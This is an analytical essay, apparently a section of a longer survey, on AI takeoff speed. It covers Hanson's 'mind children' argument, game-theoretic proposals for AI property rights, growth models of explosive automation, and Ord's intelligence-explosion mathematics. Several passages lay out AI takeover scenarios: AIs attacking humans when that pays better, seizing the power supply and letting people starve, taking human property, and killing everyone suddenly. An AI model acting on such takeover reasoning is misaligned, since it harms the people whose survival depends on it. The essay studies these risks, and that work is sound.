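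Hanson has made much the same point about fast change. He published a short response to a chapter on the intelligence explosion by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who were then colleagues of Yudkowsky. The forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces his response. He argued that their worries had little to do with machines. Values have changed faster whenever human power has grown faster. If growth speeds up and people live at least as long as before, each person lives through more change in both values and power. Older people then share the world with younger ones who are more powerful and whose values they dislike. Hanson quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon on the dangers of AI but replaced their words for machines with "descendants".

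Hanson concedes more here than he seems to when he says that faster change widens the gap between overlapping generations, because his argument against Chalmers relied on those generations having comparable power. Both claims can be true, since the earlier one was about immediate neighbours, but then the traditional methods have to work across a wider gap than they ever have before. The passage he altered gives a reason they might fail: Muehlhauser and Salamon feared that people could not negotiate with such machines, because people would have nothing to offer that the machines could not produce more effectively themselves.

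### Are machines our descendants?

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted progress to slow down until people knew how to build AI with stable and desirable goals. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism". He argued that value totalitarians would give up growth in ability until they could be sure of controlling everyone's values, much as political totalitarians give up economic growth to keep political control. He doubted that the plan could work, because it needs AI with a transparent design to be among the earliest and most efficient kinds. It also needs either every team to agree on good values, or the first successful team to have good values and then stop all the others. He was wary of the power this would concentrate, and compared the plan to bringing up children so committed to certain teachings that they can no longer question them. Even so, he accepted that it belonged among the possible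 responses.

The person who reposted the comment did not think Muehlhauser and Salamon would recognise themselves in it, and replied on their behalf that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child would convince nobody that we should treat it as we treat our children. Someone has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the respects that matter. The charge of brainwashing also applies whether developers build a friendly AI or an unfriendly one, because if they can build either, they decide what the AI will value. Choosing the unfriendly one is not more respectful just because it is easier to build. Another commenter objected that human generations have quarrelled over which god to worship or which enemies they may kill, whereas a machine might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

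In a later essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson made the kind of argument the reposter had asked for. He used "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. By this definition, he argued, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He wrote that people are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value things such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and that those systems will tend to pass these tendencies on to the systems they build. He concluded that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that an instinct to fight them is an evolutionary mistake.

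This answers the comparison with a computer virus fairly well, since a system trained on human writing takes in much of human culture and a virus takes in almost none. But a machine can know all about friendship without valuing it, just as a con artist understands trust better than most honest people do. The inheritance also shrinks with each generation. If each machine kept 99% of the inheritance from the one before, a machine 889 generations after the first would keep about one part in 7,600 of what made the first one a descendant.

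In the forum post *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI*, a critic described a hypothetical alien machine that alters sperm and eggs so that children grow up with exactly their parents' values. The critic thought parents should refuse to use it, because it would take away their children's flexibility and freedom. So one can reject total control over a child's values, as Hanson does, and still object to a successor that shares hardly any of one's own.

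The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined Hanson's position in a 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. Hanson says that people who worry about AI "other" it, meaning they treat it as an alien group to fear. As Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning, these people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people and seize their property, and more likely to leave a future with almost nothing of value. Hanson believes that both expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to partiality for one's own group.

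Carlsmith thought Hanson moved too quickly from the premise that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. He also thought Hanson took for granted that law would go on protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power. This second objection is close to Chalmers's doubt about contracts, and it applies whether the AIs gained that power in a weekend or over fifty years.

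Carlsmith was more interested in Hanson's claim that human values would drift very far even without AI. Suppose they drift so far that distant generations care about nothing we would find worthwhile. Anyone who wants the future to be good then has a reason to seek more influence over the values of later humans as well, but no reason to worry less about machines.

Carlsmith gave little weight to the natural retort that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us, because almost any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that its makers did not give it different values. He preferred to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this answer, because he thinks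 that values changed mainly through competition and circumstance, with little help from reasoning. Carlsmith nevertheless shared some of Hanson's unease about control, and granted that present methods of training AI raise more serious worries about brainwashing than simply choosing which mind to create.

After Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Hanson (2025) returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He took one of their core arguments to be that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other conditions. His title suggests his objection, that such reasoning would condemn any large change in our descendants, human or not. Some people accept much of that conclusion. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace told Hanson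 that it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson replied that values have changed greatly throughout the history of civilisation and that we should expect them to keep changing. Grace's worry does not depend on speed, since a speed-up only brings the result forward into the lifetime of the person who objects to it.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Barnett raised another part of Hanson's view, that AIs will not necessarily unite against people. Clever humans could band together and defeat everyone else, but they have varied interests and do not think of themselves as one side. Barnett thought that many stories of AI takeover assume the AIs will unite. Someone replied that unless the AIs are reliably aligned, the result for humans may be the same whether or not they form a coalition. Two armies can ruin a farm by fighting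 over it, although neither has anything against the farmer. Division among AIs would rule out foom, but it would protect humans only if enough of the AIs gain from dealing with them.

### When the stronger side keeps its contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to examine when that would be so. In their model, humans and AIs with conflicting goals each get 3,000 units of value if they ignore each other. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and both end up worse off than if neither had. A contract not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left in which to sue.

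Courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side's total exceeds the 5,000 units that a successful surprise attack would bring, so peace becomes the better choice. This holds only while each side trusts the other not to attack, because the best response to an expected attack is still to attack.

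The model ignores discounting, which means giving less weight to gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in writing that including it would generally just mean more trades. If every trade has the same chance of being the last, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, an AI would have to be about 80% confident that trade with humans will last another year. At lower confidence, no number of planned trades is enough. The figures are illustrative, but any model of this kind depends on how long the stronger side expects to want what the weaker side sells. Faster trading would help, as Hanson's remark about relative rates suggests, though a human can do only so much work in a day.

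Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable even after machines do every job better. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for harder work. But if it was short of energy, keeping people alive would use up the resource it most needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also accept that an AI powerful enough to win a war without losing anything, and with no use for human work, would have no reason to cooperate. Even where trade benefits both sides, people might not earn enough from it to live on.

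A speed-up can make promises between generations harder to trust. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) considers a weak party that is about to become strong. To avoid a fight now, the weak party must promise the stronger one a share of what it will gain later. If power shifts far and fast enough, the rising party is certain to want to break that promise once it can. The stronger party foresees this and uses its power while it still has the advantage. Hanson's retirement contracts depend on a similar promise, since people would pay in while they are strong and collect when they are weak. Human pensions survive partly because power shifts slowly and the people who pay them will need pensions too. The promise behind Hanson's contracts can fail even without foom, if power shifts far enough before the payment is due.

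The rising side can sometimes make its promise believable. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, pointed out that states create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes to limit their own future strength, so that the other side has no reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein want something similar for AIs. They oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, since people who expected a sudden jump in AI power would have less reason to keep their own promises. They would also let the law forbid AIs to increase their abilities without human oversight, and punish those that did by taking away money or the right to trade. Under this plan, contracts protect people only if someone also limits how fast AIs gain power.

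There are few historical tests of such theories, because the large and rapid economic shifts they require are "exceedingly rare", according to Monteiro and Debs (2018) in *An Economic Theory of War*. Cases in which one side pulled ahead over decades are more common. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, studied how white settlers and Native Americans settled disputes over land, and explained the choice between fighting and bargaining by what each cost. According to figures in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had good reason to buy it. Afterwards, a standing army could fight for them. The army cannot be the whole explanation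 if the peaceful period ended nearer 1830, the date given in Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*. Either way, the stronger side made treaties with weaker nations for decades, then turned to war without a sudden increase in its power.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks the strong can have reason to respect the property of people who produce nothing. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states do not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war. His main answer is that every other owner would then fear being next and stop working and investing. He thinks AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone for the same reason.

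Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), objected that AIs could protect the property of everyone who still does something worthwhile and take everyone else's. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will become useless when better ones exist, but will still own its savings. A rule that lets the useful take property from the useless would therefore threaten every AI that expects to become obsolete.

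This is the best version of Hanson's comparison, because it gives each generation of machines a selfish reason to protect those far behind it, including humans. A speed-up strengthens that reason, since a machine that will be obsolete next year has more to fear from such a rule than one with a century of work ahead. But each generation must expect another after it. In *Future Generations*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson's podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard, one of them observes that people will keep cooperating while the chance of the series ending in any one period is low, although some generation will eventually be surprised to find itself the last. Machines might also escape obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi raised this possibility and asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought upgrading AIs would be easier, because their makers can record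 what the AIs learned from and inspect every artificial neuron.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole approach in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as a farmer can take his hens' eggs without anyone suspecting him of being a thief. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or together build another AI that they all trust, and humans could not take part in either. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect humans to end up with nearly all the power in a city whose laws gave most of the property to mice and told the human residents to obey them.

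But hens and mice have never owned shares in the same companies as farmers or sued them in the same courts. If humans and AIs do so for decades, their claims will be hard to separate, and an AI that proposed to cancel only the humans' claims would have to convince other AIs that it wouldn't cancel theirs next. That would be easy if minds could be inspected reliably, but Assadi doubts inspection will be that reliable, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He also says his argument depends on the speed of takeoff, since a slow takeoff leaves more time to bring AIs into the existing system of property. He thinks AIs are most likely to take everything if a separate and extremely powerful society of them suddenly meets ours, as British settlers met the Tasmanians, with whom they shared no law.

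The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi, because their dealings with the United States were gradual and governed by law. They had treaties with the federal government, and many had taken up the modern farming that Jefferson urged on them. Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the removal harmed American interests because other tribes then found American offers harder to trust, but the government kept the land despite that harm.

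## Measuring takeoff by economic output

Assadi's argument depends on a slow takeoff, but people who write about AI have used "slow" for anything from a few years to several centuries. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar time. As AI Impacts summarises his classes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Applying these classes requires knowing when a takeoff begins and ends, and AI Impacts points out that the criteria are usually vague. The same events might count as a thirty-year takeoff if measured from the first useful chatbot, or a six-month one if measured from the first machine that could do any job.

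### What counts as slow

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected the same pattern at slower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output is a convenient measure because statisticians already track it, and using it doesn't require deciding which machine was the first to count as intelligent. Christiano also thought output would rise along with AI's other large effects, including military ones.

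Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy has never sustained anything close to that. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between economist Matt Clancy and AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, discusses the double-digit growth of countries such as China and South Korea. But those countries were catching up with richer ones, whose technology they could copy.

A "slow" takeoff can still be abrupt. Suppose the world economy grows 3% one year, and the growth rate then doubles annually, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Output slightly more than doubles over the four years from 6% to 48%, so this takeoff is slow. Yet in only five years, the world goes from ordinary growth to nearly doubling its output in a year. A fast takeoff needs a sharper jump, such as growth of 3%, 30% and 300% in successive years. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* therefore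 treats "slow" as something of a misnomer and prefers "continuous", meaning that growth follows a single curve, however steep, without switching to a new one.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense nearly always includes explosive growth, because growth that climbs from 19% to 100% a year has to pass the 30% threshold. The only exception would be if growth levelled off before reaching 30%. So slow takeoff, the best-known alternative to foom, is a version of the fast growth that Hanson had in mind.

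The definition doesn't specify who owns the output or what the AI systems value. In a slow takeoff, one company could still produce most of the growth and end up more powerful than everyone else combined. Growth in a fast takeoff could be spread across thousands of firms.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and nearly as useful. He argued that AI will be able to raise annual growth to perhaps 50% before it can double world output in a year, probably years before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of guns, which started out worse than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a chain reaction doesn't happen until several breakthroughs are combined.

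### Why growth models predict an explosion

Christiano focused on the order of events and assumed that AI would eventually make output grow extremely fast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine that assumption in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They start from the fact that investment can buy more machines but not more people. If AI can replace human workers, investment can also expand the workforce, as fast as firms can build computers.

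Hanson had modelled this in 2001. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in his model, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he took to be 40% a year. Output would then double about every two years. This is slower than the forecast he based on past eras, but it comes from a standard growth model.

New ideas can make growth faster still. Let output be *Y* = *AK*<sup>β</sup>, where *K* is everything investment can buy, now including AI workers, and *A* is how productively the economy uses it. If a firm builds an exact copy of a factory and its workforce, its output should double, which means that β is 1. A larger economy also does more research, which raises *A*, though by less each time because ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States that doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by about 25%.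 Doubling both *K* and research effort therefore multiplies output by about 2.5, and the extra output funds the next doubling sooner. Growth would keep speeding up even if copying the factory and workforce less than doubled output, as long as β stayed above 0.68.

Erdil and Besiroglu also modeled growth without new ideas. At the hardware prices they used, enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000. In their model, AI workers at that price bring growth of 30% a year if the economy saves and invests about a fifth of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If slow investment delays the buildup of the AI workforce by a few years, growth is only slightly lower. They make the bold assumption that AI software will use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and that each copy will be as productive as an average American worker.

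Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found that none ruled it out. Energy and land are harder to multiply than chips, but people who raise this objection rarely work out how much growth the shortage would still allow. They considered regulation a stronger objection, since governments could restrict how firms train and use AI. But holding growth down for long would require governments around the world to keep cooperating, despite enormous rewards for abandoning the restrictions and the falling cost of training AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned against much confidence in that figure, because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

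Even if AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy gave only a 10% to 20% chance that growth would reach ten times its usual rate and stay there for a decade. Besiroglu gave 65%. In Clancy's example, invention involves a huge number of tasks, all of them necessary, and each takes 1% more work every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they replace can help with the rest, which offsets the extra work. Technology then advances at a steady pace while automation continues. This is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines took over from dockers, assembly-line workers and clerks who did sums by hand, and American growth per person stayed near 2% a year.

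Besiroglu replied that those machines each did a narrow job and often forced firms to reorganise around them, whereas one general AI could take over many jobs at once with less disruption. He also thought hard-to-automate tasks would delay an explosion without preventing it. Machines would keep improving at everything else, and when someone automated the last tasks, all that unused productivity would take effect at once. If he is right, steady progress in AI could produce a sudden jump in output.

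### Weak links

Clancy took his example from work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later tried to measure how much such bottlenecks matter. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At any value below 1, every task is a "weak link", and the scarcest tasks limit total output.

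If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all work that people do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. That would raise output by less than a fifth.

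The second result depends heavily on σ. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The replaced office workers stay idle in this calculation, whereas in Clancy's example they move to the remaining tasks and speed them up.

Jones and Tonetti's full model allows automation to spread and to speed up research. If automation continues at the pace of American business as a whole since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines can do every task. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

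These projections need an estimate of how many tasks machines took over in the past. Jones and Tonetti got theirs by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic". From it they calculate that since 1950 machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If tasks were really automated at half the rate ChatGPT gave, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. Their results have also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, credits automation with around half of past growth. In the late March version, they estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

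Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper whose fastest scenario has growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier and predicts growth of at least 30% by then. Economists and AI optimists both accept that growth explodes if machines can do everything, but they disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Neither side can learn much about that from today's economy, because people still do so many of those tasks.

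Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. This may be the most useful point in this research for assessing Hanson's challenge. Faster growth requires machines to strengthen nearly every link in the chain, while breaking a single link is enough to do harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay to conclude that the effect on growth will be small for some time, even if AI's abilities keep growing very rapidly. On this view, people could face serious danger from AI while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

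### Danger before growth

In a written exchange, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of a fast takeoff as economic growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30% (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so there is never a year of 3,000% growth.

Yudkowsky thought output would stay on trend because slow institutions delay new technology's effect on the economy. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused most of the delay after that, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. Similarly, self-driving cars add nothing to output until they are allowed on the road. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation might prevent explosive growth, while Yudkowsky sees it as a reason to expect no warning of a takeoff in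 the growth figures.

He also rejected the premise that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same impact. He argued that chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. The chimpanzees are the better example, since a company that comes second may do badly only because the winner took its customers. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of AI as useful as they can.

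Someone who doesn't expect foom can still doubt that economic output is a good measure of takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) says he thinks people will probably lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI before growth in world output rises noticeably, say to 9% a year. Before the world economy can speed up, firms have to design new products, build factories and run AI more cheaply than they can hire people. But a political faction could find it worthwhile to pay a million dollars a day for a single AI.

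Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse it. World output was still on its old trend, and its growth did not pick up much until about 1850. The example shows that power can change hands on a huge scale without showing up in total output, because conquest mostly changes who owns things. It is a weaker guide to timing, since the conquests took two centuries and AI might affect both output and power within a few years.

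In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Barnett added that steam engines, electric motors and computers may even have reduced growth at first, while firms paid to reorganise around them. Christiano remained unconvinced. Kokotajlo reports him as replying that companies will develop AI products far more quickly than earlier technologies, so they will have time to use each system widely before a much better one appears. Kokotajlo says the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up. He claims that the two have different causes, so nobody should use one to estimate when the other will happen.

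Researchers can avoid part of this problem by defining takeoff in terms of ability. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, likewise separate what AI can do from its use and its effects on society. They cite a 2023 survey in which the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. It is hard to see why employers would take 69 years to adopt machines that were better at every task. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were worded, since rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

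### Ability and output in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the earlier pace and tenfold at the new one.

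The economic statistics published that month look much more ordinary. Axios reported that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

The AI industry is growing much faster than the rest of the economy. In *Import AI 459*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a 2026 paper by the economists Korinek and McKelvey that treats American AI as an economy of its own. They estimate that it produced about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of US output, and find that its quality-adjusted output is growing by roughly 2,600% a year. Spending on computing for AI rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025.

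| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| US output, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| World output in a four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| US spending on computing for AI, 2025 | 143% | 9 months |
| Time horizon of the leading AI models | about 900% | 3.6 months |
| US "AI economy", adjusted for quality | 2,600% | 2.5 months |

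Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) explains why the adjusted figure is so much larger than the growth in spending. Each dollar buys more computing power than it did a year earlier, and the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year. Statisticians have long made similar adjustments for other products whose quality improves. But the price of a given level of ability is falling almost as fast as the quantity rises, so the industry's revenue grows much more slowly than the adjusted figure. And 27 times as much AI doesn't make its users 27 times better off, just as a household wouldn't be 27 times better off if its water bill bought 27 times as much water. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy, even infinite output from one group of tasks may add little to the total.

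The measures of ability probably overstate how quickly AI is becoming useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures from 2024, but suggests that the speedup may be weaker for tasks whose answers are hard to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. The tasks AI completed there were messier and much shorter than the benchmarks would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI finishes 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's trend implied. Part of the gap between measured ability and economic output therefore exists because tests differ from ordinary work.

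Even with a large discount for this, AI's abilities are growing many times faster than economic output. Ordinary growth is therefore poor evidence that AI systems are weak, and a government that waited for 19% growth before preparing for dangerous systems could easily wait too long. Hanson contrasted foom with a general speeding up of civilisation. The figures for 2026 fit neither description, since AI's abilities are rising steeply while the economy is growing only slightly faster than before. If that continued, people could have reason to worry about powerful AI without either foom or explosive growth.

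But the gap does not show which account of takeoff is right, because nearly all of them allow for it. Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the end, and Jones and Tonetti expect it to rise slowly until machines can do the last tasks. Christiano's slow takeoff also has to begin with a period when AI has improved a great deal but output has not yet risen to match. The growth figures cover one country, and a single quarter is too short to establish a trend. None of the numbers in the table shows whether one AI project is leaving the others behind, or whether a machine that can finish long programming tasks could also seize power.

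Future output figures may not settle the matter either. A slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, requires a four-year doubling of output, so AI that is useful but not yet superintelligent has to be in wide use for about that long. If superintelligence arrives after only two years and then doubles output within months, the takeoff is fast by this definition, even if every improvement was small and hundreds of firms shared in it. Whether there is time for a slow takeoff depends on how quickly AI can help build its successors.

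## When AI that improves AI grows suddenly, and when only fast

How much that help speeds things up depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Researchers often study this with an equation from the economics of growth, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

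Here *A* is some measure of AI ability and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* describes how strongly present ability speeds up further progress.

### What *r* decides

Each time *A* doubles, its percentage growth rate changes by a factor of 2<sup>*r*−1</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the last.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Resulting growth |
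|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | With the square of time |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | Infinite on a definite date |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite on a definite date |

When *r* is between 0 and 1, ability grows by a larger amount each year but by a smaller percentage. When *r* is above 1, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Mathematicians call the date when the curve reaches infinity a singularity. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the singularity is less than eight years away. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. Those who use such models think the curve could describe events well for a while, until some limit stops the growth.

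To work out *r*, modellers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery by only 62%. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so technology can't keep growing exponentially.

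Now suppose that AI does the research. Let *A* measure how much research work AI software gets out of each chip, and let *C* be the computing power available for research. The AI workforce is then *L* = *CA*, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ(*CA*)<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup> = δ*C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If computing power stays fixed, δ*C*<sup>λ</sup> is a constant, so this is the first equation again with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because better software then enlarges the research workforce by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research. With λ at 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives an *r* of 1.2. A β of 0.9 gives an *r* of 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Researchers often report the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles.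 This ratio is above 1 whenever *r* is above 1, and vice versa.

Ord points out that this version of the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips produce ever more AI work, and does not directly model AI becoming more intelligent. He thinks it may still be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also choose to work on making AI more intelligent.

### Why loop time matters

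The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such round the "generation time", but "loop time" avoids confusion with human generations.

If every round takes at least a month, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite however large the gains are. Ord proves that for a singularity, loop times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those rounds must add up to infinity. Loop times of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not shrink fast enough, because their sum has no limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. But if the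 *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, there is a singularity even if that round adds only 1/*n* to ability.

Many kinds of growth therefore eventually overtake every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level and still speeding up, but it will never reach infinity. Ord considers this the default kind of faster-than-exponential growth once the model includes loop time.

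The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early version of Chalmers's speed explosion in 1985. In his version, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, the process reaches a singularity at year 4. The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months, and with one in which AI never helps.

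| Time | Speed with no minimum loop time | Speed with a 3-month minimum | Speed without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Year 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| Year 4 | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| Year 5 | | 512 | 5.7 |
| Year 6 | | 8,192 | 8 |

The three-month minimum removes the singularity, but at year 5 computers are still 90 times as fast as they would have been without AI. Their speed keeps doubling every three months, the pace Hanson projects for the next era of the economy.

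A minimum loop time also limits the advantage a lead gives. If a rival follows the same path three months behind and there is no minimum, the leader's advantage grows without limit as year 4 approaches. Even a one-day lead eventually becomes overwhelming. With the minimum, both end up doubling every three months and the leader stays twice as fast as the rival, though a two-year lead would make it 256 times as fast. So an explosion with no minimum loop time would tend to produce foom by itself, while one with a minimum would do so only if the leader began well ahead or could hold its rivals back. Ord still expects AI that improves AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

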